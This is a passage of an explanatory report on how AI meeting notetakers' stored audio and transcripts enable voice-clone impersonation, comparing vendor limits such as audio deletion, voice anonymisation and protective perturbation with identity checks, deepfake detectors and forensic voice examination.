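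Permissions for connected services need the same care. Granola connects to AI assistants through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give them access to outside data. The connection uses a personal key and can read only the notes the key's owner may see, so one employee's assistant can't open a colleague's private notes. It may still reach years of meetings that the employee can see. In an interview with Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, Granola's Chris Pedregal said that MCP use was growing faster than anything else the company charts, and that AI agents go back to old material in a way people seldom did.

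A vendor could limit each connection to meeting titles and dates, to one folder or to the last month's meetings, and make it expire unless the user renews it. Users would lose some convenience, since an assistant limited to the last month couldn't answer questions about last year's meetings.

Notetakers can also request broad permissions for themselves. Barnes & Thornburg says one click by an employee can give Otter.ai access to that person's calendar, email, Teams and chat. Otter then joins the person's meetings, including those they declined, and emails other attendees, prompting some to grant access too. The firm advises administrators to block unapproved applications and review permissions that staff have already granted. A vendor could save administrators much of that work by requesting access only to the calendar.

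Finally, a vendor could stop saving a separate audio track for each speaker, which would mainly hinder a thief with thousands of meetings to sort. Zoom already makes these tracks optional. People who only want notes would lose nothing without them, but podcast editors would miss the feature.

### Limits on reuse

Some vendors promise not to train AI on customers' meetings. SuperOffice says it doesn't use meeting data to improve AI models, and OpenAI says it doesn't train on audio from record mode. Granola bars its AI suppliers from training on customers' data. Granola's *Security, privacy, and how it all works* says the company's own training on anonymised data is off by default for Enterprise users. On the Business plan each employee has to opt out separately, so a manager who wants the whole team excluded has to rely on everyone to do so.

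A ban on training reduces the risk of impersonation mainly when the vendor trains on raw audio, because such training requires copies that the customer's retention settings don't cover.

Vendors could also limit the imitations of people that their own products make. Interpreting software can translate speech into another language in an imitation of the speaker's voice. An avatar presents a script with a person's face and voice, and a "digital twin" is software meant to respond to people or attend meetings as that person.

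Interpreter and avatar features can copy a person's voice or likeness without using recordings of past meetings. When Microsoft announced its Interpreter for Teams in November 2024, it said the software would simulate a participant's voice only if that person agreed, either in a prompt during the meeting or in the settings. Zoom's custom avatars, announced a month earlier, start from a video that users record of themselves for that purpose. A vendor that requires people to take steps like these before it copies them has little need to use archived meetings.

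Digital twins are harder to separate from impersonation, because building one takes information about how a person argues and what they care about, and past meetings are the obvious source. Khan and colleagues tested a stand-in that built its profile of a participant from the first 60% of the same meeting. An employer with three years of transcripts could try to build a twin of a former employee. A rule requiring consent from the person being copied, instead of the account holder, would stop a vendor from offering this.

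Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, give reasons to want such a rule before the products mature. They listed 82 risks, drawn from 569 recorded incidents, 1,067 reports from people in the United States and 2,221 Reddit discussions. In one recurring pattern, recordings are reused, and people who lent their voices to speech datasets a decade ago now face risks that nobody had explained to them. They also argue that lesser-known people are less able than celebrities to get a copy taken down. The NO FAKES Act, a US bill against unauthorised digital replicas, had not become law when they wrote.

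A consent rule applies only to the vendor's own software, so anyone who can download a recording can take it to a separate cloning service. Sharma and colleagues cite the case of a high school athletic director who used voice cloning to fabricate racist remarks by the school's principal. People inside an organisation often have legitimate accounts, so a consent prompt in the meeting assistant would not stop them. Consent is worth requiring for its own sake, but its value against fraud depends on the limits on downloads and stored audio.

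### Replacing the voice

If a company needs to keep recordings, the vendor could anonymise the voices in the stored copies. Voice anonymisation software extracts what someone said, discards as much as it can of how their voice sounds, and generates the speech again in another voice.

Researchers test voice anonymisation with software that plays the attacker and tries to match anonymised speech to its speaker by voice similarity. Lowering the similarity threshold for a match produces more false matches and fewer missed ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally frequent. According to *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026), a rate of 0% means the attacker identifies every speaker, and 50% means the attacker is guessing.

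The rate depends heavily on how well the attacker has prepared. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) compares systems against an attacker who also has the anonymising software and runs known recordings of the speaker through it before comparing them with the anonymised speech. *LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that replaces a voice during a live conversation. The paper uses the challenge's 2024 rules and its 2026 rules, which add an attacker trained in advance on a large amount of converted speech.

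| Attacker's matching software | Equal error rate, 2024 rules | Equal error rate, 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary speech | 48.8% | 26.1% |
| Retrained on speech anonymised by the same system | 32.3% | 18.0% |

The same system is therefore nearly perfect against the weakest attacker and mediocre against the strongest. It is still far better than no protection, since unaltered speech gave about 5%. The words survive well, with speech recognition getting 4.3% of them wrong, compared with 1.8% for the original recordings. Emotion survives less well. Software that sorted speech by emotion was right 44% of the time on average across the categories, down from 70%. The live version adds a delay of 340 to 500 milliseconds, which would be noticeable in conversation but wouldn't matter for a stored file.

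Tsaprazlis, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?*, looked for a guarantee that holds against any attacker, however well prepared. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about the input. For an anonymising process A, any two speakers' voices x and x′, and any set of possible results S, it requires that

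Pr[A(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(x′) ∈ S]

A smaller privacy budget (ε) means stronger protection. With ε = 1, no result can be more than 2.7 times as likely for one speaker as for another. With ε = 100, the permitted ratio has 44 digits, so the guarantee has no practical meaning.

The researchers tried two ways of meeting this requirement, with recordings of 109 speakers and 2,000 comparisons for each kind of attack. One adds random noise to the numbers that describe a voice before generating new speech from them. At budgets below about 2,600, the equal error rate no longer changed with the budget, and the researchers suspect that the apparent privacy came from the speech generator breaking down. Even near that point, an attacker who had recordings of the same sentence could identify 20% to 30% of genuine matches while wrongly accepting 1% of non-matches.

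The other way replaces the speaker's voice with that of a real donor from a pool of 527. The software scores each donor's similarity to the speaker, s, from −1 to 1, and picks one at random with a probability proportional to e^(εs/4), where ε is the privacy budget. A small budget makes the choice almost uniform, and a large one makes donors who sound like the speaker more likely. When each speaker kept the same donor throughout, the attacker did no better than guessing at any budget. A vendor could therefore choose a small, meaningful budget with no measured loss of quality.

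Tsaprazlis and colleagues did not test an attacker retrained on the anonymised speech, the kind of attacker that weakened LiveAnon's protection most, but their mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on such a test. The guarantee covers only the voice, so the words pass through unchanged. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* also notes that anonymising the voice doesn't remove names, places and other details in what people say.

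These tests measure how well an attacker can identify the speaker, but a meeting archive usually names the speaker next to each line. An impostor who knows that the altered voice belongs to the finance manager still doesn't have her real voice, and a clone made from the file should sound like the donor. An error rate of 18% shows that some trace of the speaker remains, though software can probably match recordings from much less than a cloner needs. That is an inference, because none of these groups tried to clone anyone from anonymised audio.

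Vendors could also offer to anonymise only one speaker, such as a guest who never agreed to their terms. *Target speaker anonymization in multi-speaker recordings* (2025) describes a way to alter a chosen speaker's voice in a mixed recording and leave the others unchanged. An attacker with the same software, working from the mixed recording, had an equal error rate of 36% to 39% under the 2024 rules.

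### Adding sound that spoils a clone

Protective perturbation alters a recording so that cloning software should register a different voice, while people still hear roughly the same one. The usual method adds a small disturbance δ to a recording x, chosen to change the software's description of the voice, E(x), as much as possible. It does this by maximising ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ while keeping δ below a set loudness.

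*ClearMask* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) alters a recording without adding noise. It removes a few narrow frequency bands, shifts the texture of the sound and adds an echo of under 30 milliseconds. Tests covered 100 speakers and five cloning systems, including those of the companies ElevenLabs and Play.ht. A voice-matching program rejected 1% of ElevenLabs clones made from ordinary recordings and 99.2% of those made from protected ones. The study's 28 listeners judged that over 90% of clones from unprotected speech sounded the same as or similar to the real person, while fewer than 2% of clones from protected speech sounded even similar.

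The protection makes speech harder to understand. On a standard intelligibility scale from 0 to 1, protected recordings scored 0.65, and the version for live calls, LiveMask, scored 0.59. *SceneGuard* (Sang and Liu, 2025) treats 0.85 as the threshold for high intelligibility. LiveMask adds only about 30 milliseconds of delay, but it must be prepared with 150 seconds of the user's speech, so someone must first have a clean sample of the voice it protects.

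Sang and Liu took the opposite approach and made the added sound audible. Their SceneGuard mixes in background noise that suits the recording, such as street or airport sounds, and adjusts when it is loudest. The recordings remained easy to follow, with an intelligibility score of 0.986 and 3.6% of words misrecognised, but the protection was weak. Their main result, a 5.5% fall in speaker similarity, comes from comparing protected recordings with clean ones. They used this comparison as a stand-in for fully training a voice model, which they did not do. When they cloned voices from short reference clips, the protection lowered the share of clones that passed a similarity threshold from 20.0% to 13.3%.

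An impostor can make several clones and use the best. If the attempts were independent, five would give at least one success 67% of the time with clean recordings and 51% with protected ones. Sang and Liu also report that compressing or filtering the protected audio further lowers its similarity to the speaker, and they count this as stronger protection. But filtering damages any recording, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from SceneGuard without the same test on unprotected speech.

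*Before the Mic* (Ning, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hardware protection called EchoMask, a 3D-printed part that clips onto a microphone and needs no power. Its cavities resonate at around 500 hertz, a frequency region that carries much of what distinguishes one voice from another. Small movements shift the resonance, so the effect keeps changing. In tests with 16 people, four microphones and four phones, more than 90% of attempts to match the recorded voice to its owner failed, while Google's speech recognition still transcribed over 95% of the words correctly.

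It is the only measure here that a participant could take without anyone else's cooperation, which suits someone in Cruz's position. But the researchers tested voice matching, not cloning. Fifty listeners gave the altered speech average ratings above 4 out of 5 for intelligibility, clarity and naturalness, so it evidently still sounds like ordinary speech. If colleagues can also still recognise the speaker, a clone made from the altered speech might sound familiar to them too. The part would also need a different shape for a laptop's built-in microphone, which many people use in meetings.

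Protections of this kind have to work against attackers who know about them, and there is little evidence that they do. Wang and colleagues tried common audio clean-up methods and tried to undo the echo, but neither restored a usable clone. However, they designed both the defence and the attack, which seldom produces the hardest test. They also judged that retraining a cloning system to cope with protected speech would be impractical, because it would take more than 20 days for one older system. A criminal group would need to do this only once and could then use the retrained system on every protected recording. Sang and Liu did not test SceneGuard against attackers who had studied it, and Ning and colleagues leave stronger defences against such attackers to future work.

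Sang and Liu argue that inaudible protections are especially fragile because ordinary noise removal and compression tend to strip out what people can't hear. In one case they cite, noise removal raised the similarity of clones from 0.204 to 0.284. A recording made today also has to resist the cloning software of several years from now, and nobody can strengthen a copy that a thief already has. Deleting audio or using a donor's voice doesn't depend on a particular cloning system failing, so these limits should remain effective for longer.

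### Playback, ownership and new recordings

People who write slowly or miss a word need playback. Sheffield Hallam University's *Playing a Recording*, a guide to note-taking software, explains how the software highlights each note as the audio reaches the matching moment, and how a listener can slow the audio down or reduce background noise. Some products also tie the transcript to the audio. According to Wavenoter's *Can I delete the audio but keep the transcript?*, deleting the audio in its app also deletes the transcript unless the user exports it first. A vendor that wants people to delete recordings would have to let them keep the transcript in the app.

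A short playback window, like any short retention period, mainly protects people who rarely speak. Keeping only the audio passages where the software was unsure of the words would not help regular speakers much either, since a few seconds of audio are enough for an instant voice clone.

Anonymised audio could resolve this conflict by letting users replay the passage without keeping the original voice in the archive. Its usefulness for checking the transcript depends on how the new speech is made. Tsaprazlis and colleagues generate it from the transcript, so if the software transcribed "fifteen" as "fifty", the new voice would say "fifty" and nobody could catch the mistake by listening. LiveAnon works from the speech recogniser's internal signals before they become words, so it would be better for checking, though those signals also contain some errors.

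Companies that object to limits because they own their records have a strong argument against a ban on saving audio, but a weaker one against leaving it off by default. If a vendor saves audio only when the host asks for it, a customer can still record a negotiation that may end in court, and the employees who have to remember to turn recording on are the ones with a reason to want it. Customers can reasonably resent paying for protection. At Granola, automatic deletion of transcripts, company-wide sharing limits and a company-wide opt-out from training are all Enterprise features. Guests don't know which plan their host has bought, so a vendor that wants to protect them has to include these settings in every plan.

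Limits on stored audio don't stop an intruder from making new recordings, either by joining a live call, as BobDaHacker did, or by phoning the finance manager and recording her. But this is harder to scale. Recording 1,000 people in three-minute calls takes 50 hours even if they all answer, whereas one copied archive might contain all of them. The calls also give the victims a chance to notice that something is wrong.

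### Limits worth building in

For most meetings, the best default is to save no audio after transcription unless the host chooses to keep a recording for a stated reason and period. Granola and OpenAI already run products without stored audio, which is good evidence that enough customers will accept it. When a recording is kept, mixing all the speakers into a single track doesn't inconvenience ordinary users. Links that open only inside the organisation and connections that expire take them a little extra time. These measures are mature enough for vendors to adopt now, and they protect people without accounts as well as customers.

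Caps on bulk downloads are worth having as an alarm, mainly for detecting the theft of a whole company's meetings. Deleting voiceprints and refusing to train on meetings are reasonable privacy measures, but they do little to prevent impersonation. Anonymised playback is worth testing in a real product. Protective perturbation isn't ready to be relied on, and a customer who believes it makes a recording impossible to clone may keep that recording longer and share it more freely.

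The measures for audio don't reduce the risk from text, and vendors have much less reason to give up text. Pedregal called transcripts "this goldmine of context", and that context is valuable to both a customer's AI assistant and an impostor. A vendor could delete the word-for-word transcript after a month and keep the summary. This would remove colleagues' phrasing and many stray remarks, but the summary would still record details an impostor could use, such as that a supplier's invoice is late and who has promised to pay it.

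## Whether identity checks make limits on recordings unnecessary

Even if vendors adopted strict limits on recordings, an impostor could still use a keynote, a recorded phone call or a summary that mentions a late invoice. Security practitioners therefore focus on checking identity when someone makes a request. This approach works if the checks rely on something a meeting archive doesn't contain and staff carry them out.

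### What each check relies on

| Check | What it relies on | Effect of a stolen meeting archive |
|---|---|---|
| Calling back on a number already on file | The real person answers their own phone | Almost none, though a calendar shows when they can't answer |
| Code word | A secret the two people share | Breaks it if anyone has said the word in a recorded call |
| Question about shared work | Memory of the same events | Often breaks it |
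| Approval by a second person | Another employee's independent judgement | Weakens it if both people judge the same story |
| Sign-in tied to a device | A key stored on a phone, laptop or hardware key | None |
| Verified identity on the meeting platform | The caller's work account | None, unless the thief also has the account |

To call back safely, the clerk has to find the number independently. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026) advises people to hang up and call an official number they have looked up themselves, because scammers can fake the number on the display. At one company in a fraud survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, AFP (2026), accounts staff confirmed new bank details by calling the number in the fraudster's email. The company lost nothing, but only because its system recorded the details incorrectly and the fraudster's account later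 rejected a wire transfer.

The rule also has to cover unanswered calls: if the finance manager doesn't pick up, the payment waits.

Astranova and Issa advise executives and staff who handle money to agree on code words outside company systems, so that a breach of those systems won't reveal them. A one-time code is safer because it expires long before a thief could find it in a transcript. Xavier suggests that anyone who requests an unusual transaction on a video call should read out such a code or approve a prompt on their phone. But an impostor can persuade someone to hand over a code or approve a prompt.

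With the device-bound passkeys and hardware keys that McWalters recommends, employees have no password or code to hand over, because the private key never leaves the device. When someone signs in, the service sends a random challenge, the device signs it with that key, and the service checks the signature with the matching public key. This proves who is signing in but not who is on the phone, so it protects a payment only if the finance manager has to enter or approve the request under her own login.

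Approval by a second person often adds less protection than it seems to. Another AFP respondent described a scammer who took over a supplier's mailbox and sent false invoices, which passed every approval step. The approvers presumably all looked at the same convincing paperwork. A second approver helps more if they check with another source, for example by calling the supplier.

On a meeting platform, a work account is better evidence of identity than a typed display name or a familiar face. But many notetakers let users sign in with their work account, so a thief who stole that account to reach the notetaker's archive could also join a call as the employee, and the platform would show the identity as genuine.

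People who have lost access to their account can't use it to prove who they are. For password resets, the Massachusetts Office of the Comptroller's *Password Resets are Targets for Fraudsters* recommends a Teams or Zoom call, where staff can see the employee and, if necessary, an identity card. Without the card, staff have only the person's face and voice to go on, and criminals faked both in the Arup fraud.

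An archive of recorded meetings can also reveal a company's rules for identity checks. In AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes, Payments Fraud Is Only Getting More Sophisticated* (2026), Chris Ward of Truist, the bank that sponsors the survey, warns companies not to paste their fraud procedures into a public chatbot. A finance team that discusses those procedures in a recorded meeting takes a similar risk. Calling back still works if the impostor knows about it, but an impostor who learns that payments under a certain amount are exempt can ask for less than that amount.

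### The help desk as a way round the checks

Help desks reset passwords and replace lost devices, so a caller who deceives one can bypass even a strong sign-in. Clorox, the bleach maker, is suing Cognizant, which ran its help desk, over a 2023 attack. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Clorox alleges that Cognizant's agents repeatedly reset an employee's login protections for an impostor without checking who was calling, and that they also changed the phone number that received the employee's security codes. After that, a text to the number on file would have gone to the intruder.

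Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes a partial transcript from the suit in which an agent tells the caller, "So let me provide the password to you". Cognizant says that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of services and that it performed them reasonably.

Following the written procedure might not have stopped a well-prepared caller. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) explains that agents were supposed to send callers to a self-service tool or, if it was unavailable, ask for the employee's user name and manager's name. Neither is secret enough to prove identity, since someone with a few meeting transcripts would probably know the manager's name, and the user name might match the email address on the guest list.

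### Whether staff follow the rules

There seems to be no published figure for how often staff call back when a senior person is pressing them to hurry. The closest figures come from drills, in which a company or its contractor stages fake attacks on its own staff. Keepnet, which sells such drills, cites Verizon's 2026 breach report for a median failure rate of about 2% in simulated phone attacks and 1.4% in simulated email attacks. In voice drills covered by Keepnet's own 2024 report, 6.5% of employees disclosed sensitive information.

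These rates are low for one employee but not for a company. If each call has a 2% chance of success and the calls are independent, an impostor who makes 35 calls has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. At 6.5%, about ten calls give the same chance. Most drills also don't clone the voice of the employee's own boss. Mandiant's test did, and the security administrator dismissed two warnings.

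In AFP's survey of 465 finance professionals, 6% reported a confirmed incident involving a deepfake, while 40% weren't sure whether they had had one. Clerks who don't recognize a fake call can't report whether the identity check worked.

A rule works better if the employee can't skip it. If a payment system blocks payments to a new account until a different employee records a call-back, the check doesn't rely on the clerk to resist pressure. It can still fail if the second employee records a call that never took place, but an impostor on the phone would have to persuade both employees.

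### Software that listens for clones

Software that detects synthetic voices could spare staff some of this effort, and the best products are now very accurate on clean recordings. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) describes a test run by the company Podonos, which keeps the correct answers private. The test contains 4,524 short English clips, half real and half made by about 25 speech generators. In October 2026, two models from Neural Defend, where Selvarajan and colleagues work, made three errors each. Thirteen of the 28 systems were right at least 95% of the time. Nine of the 11 systems that anyone can download scored between 48% and 63%, and guessing would score 50%.

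The real clips in this test come from three public collections of people reading aloud, which are much easier material than a budget call. A detector could score well partly by learning what those collections sound like. King (2026) warns in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* that machine learning models will rely on flaws in how researchers build a dataset. King considers speech from unfamiliar generators the hardest problem for detectors and adds that every detector will label some genuine speech as fake. Podonos has made telephone versions of the clips but had published no results for them when Selvarajan and colleagues wrote.

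Free detectors do badly on new speech generators. *VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight free detectors on speech from ten recent systems. The best had an equal error rate (the error rate when a detector is set to miss fakes as often as it flags real speech) of 29%. Its rate was 26.7% on the original clips and 48.4%, close to guessing, when the fakes were compressed as MP3 files. Converting the fakes to telephone quality and back raised the rate only to 29.5%. The study altered only the fake speech, whereas a telephone network alters every voice, so the effect on real calls could differ.

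The most realistic test used actual telephone calls. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025) had 80 people role-play genuine and fraudulent calls to a call centre, with ten speech generators supplying the fake voices. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine speech as fake, the preferred system caught 88% of fakes fed directly into the phone and 76% of those played through a loudspeaker. These results date from 2025, and adding realistic calls to the training data improved them considerably, so current products may do better.

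Even at that level of accuracy, most alarms would be false. Suppose an accounts department takes 2,000 calls a month and two of them use cloned voices. The detector would probably catch one or both, but it would also flag about 20 genuine callers, so only about one alarm in 13 would be real.

Fake speech is harder still to detect in meetings. Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, reanalysed tests of a leading research detector against more than 160 sets of fake speech. Its errors rose sharply for generators released in 2024, and were worst when the genuine speech came from conversations, including meetings. Conference software also compresses voices and removes background noise, which can make a detector mistake real speech for fake, according to *AUDDT* (2025). *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*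 (2026) reports a similar problem with newer AI-based compression. Some detectors are trained on real speech compressed this way, as a stand-in for fakes, and these are more likely to flag genuine callers whose voices have been compressed in the same way.

A detector can correctly identify a voice as synthetic when there is no fraud. For example, it might flag the real finance manager when she speaks to a supplier in Spanish through Microsoft's Interpreter. Berisha and colleagues recommend using detectors to trigger a further check, not to decide whether to trust a caller. If the alarm is false, the clerk has only made an extra phone call.

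### Forensic examiners

Even an expert may be unable to tell afterwards whether a voice was real. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the only three examiners who routinely compare voices for criminal cases in the Czech Republic. In English, the examiners identified 94% of the fake sentences made by an open-source generator from 2022, but only 65% of those made by ElevenLabs' 2024 software. In Czech, the language of their casework, the figures were 84% and 63%.

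The two examiners made opposite mistakes on the Czech sentences. One recognised all 16 genuine sentences but caught only 4 of the 16 sentences from fully synthetic ElevenLabs recordings. The other caught all 16 fakes but judged 11 of the 16 genuine sentences synthetic. Neither made an error with high confidence, so a court would at least have seen their uncertainty.

One examiner also analysed the Czech recordings with the usual forensic tools. These produce a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the same speaker made both recordings than if different speakers did. The four genuine recordings scored between 3.1 and 388. Two of the four fully synthetic ElevenLabs recordings scored within that range, at 32.7 and 14.9, and the examiner did not flag them as synthetic.

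The tool compares speakers but doesn't test whether a human produced the sound, so a good clone should score like the person it copies. The study used two examiners and a handful of recordings, too few to show how often experts would fail. But the examiner knew that some recordings were fake, which is more warning than an ordinary case provides, and the ElevenLabs software was two years old when the study appeared. Malinka and colleagues recommend testing separately for synthetic speech, using a test validated under conditions like those of the case, and reporting an inconclusive finding where no such test is possible.

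### Small requests and harm outside the company

People who favour limits on recordings can accept that a call-back best protects a large payment and still object that companies check only a short list of actions. Colleagues also ask one another for a customer's phone number, last month's supplier list or the name of whoever is covering for someone on leave, and they usually get an answer because the other person recognises their voice. AFP lists calls seeking details of company structure, finance staff or payment processes among the phone frauds its members face, and notes that callers can use the answers in later fraud attempts.

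Checking every request would take a lot of time. An employee who received ten small spoken requests a day and spent two minutes confirming each would lose about 77 hours over a working year of 230 days. Most companies wouldn't accept that loss, and staff would soon stop checking.

Defenders of identity checks can point to an easier method for colleagues. Astranova and Issa suggest holding sensitive conversations in the company's chat system, where users have to sign in. A clerk could say, "Send me that in chat", which takes a few seconds and doesn't accuse anyone of lying. This works for many small requests, unless the impostor has taken over the colleague's account. It doesn't work for a supplier without access to the chat system, and suppliers' archives may contain the finance manager's voice too.

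Some identity checks create new recordings that an impersonator could use. Sumit Advani, a former treasurer quoted by AFP, describes a company that tightened its procedures after a fraudster faked a request for a wire transfer on Slack. It required new suppliers to confirm their bank details on a video call, which it recorded and kept. The recording is useful if a payment goes wrong, but it combines a person's face and voice with their bank details, and a thief who obtained it could use it to impersonate the supplier to other customers. A call-back with a written note of the time and number would give a thief much less to use.

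An employer's checks also protect only the employer. If someone uses the finance manager's cloned voice to call her bank, her parents or a former client, her company's payment rules don't apply. Cruz is in a similar position, since whoever took a call in her voice might never have heard of the organisation that recorded her. Malinka and colleagues raise another danger, that someone could present cloned speech in court as evidence of a threat or confession. If the examiner finds that the voice matches, the person has to persuade the court that she never said the words.

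An employer's identity checks cannot reduce the risk that someone will impersonate its staff to banks, relatives or courts. Keeping less meeting audio reduces that risk for people with no public recordings. Everyone else depends on the checks that banks, relatives and courts use.
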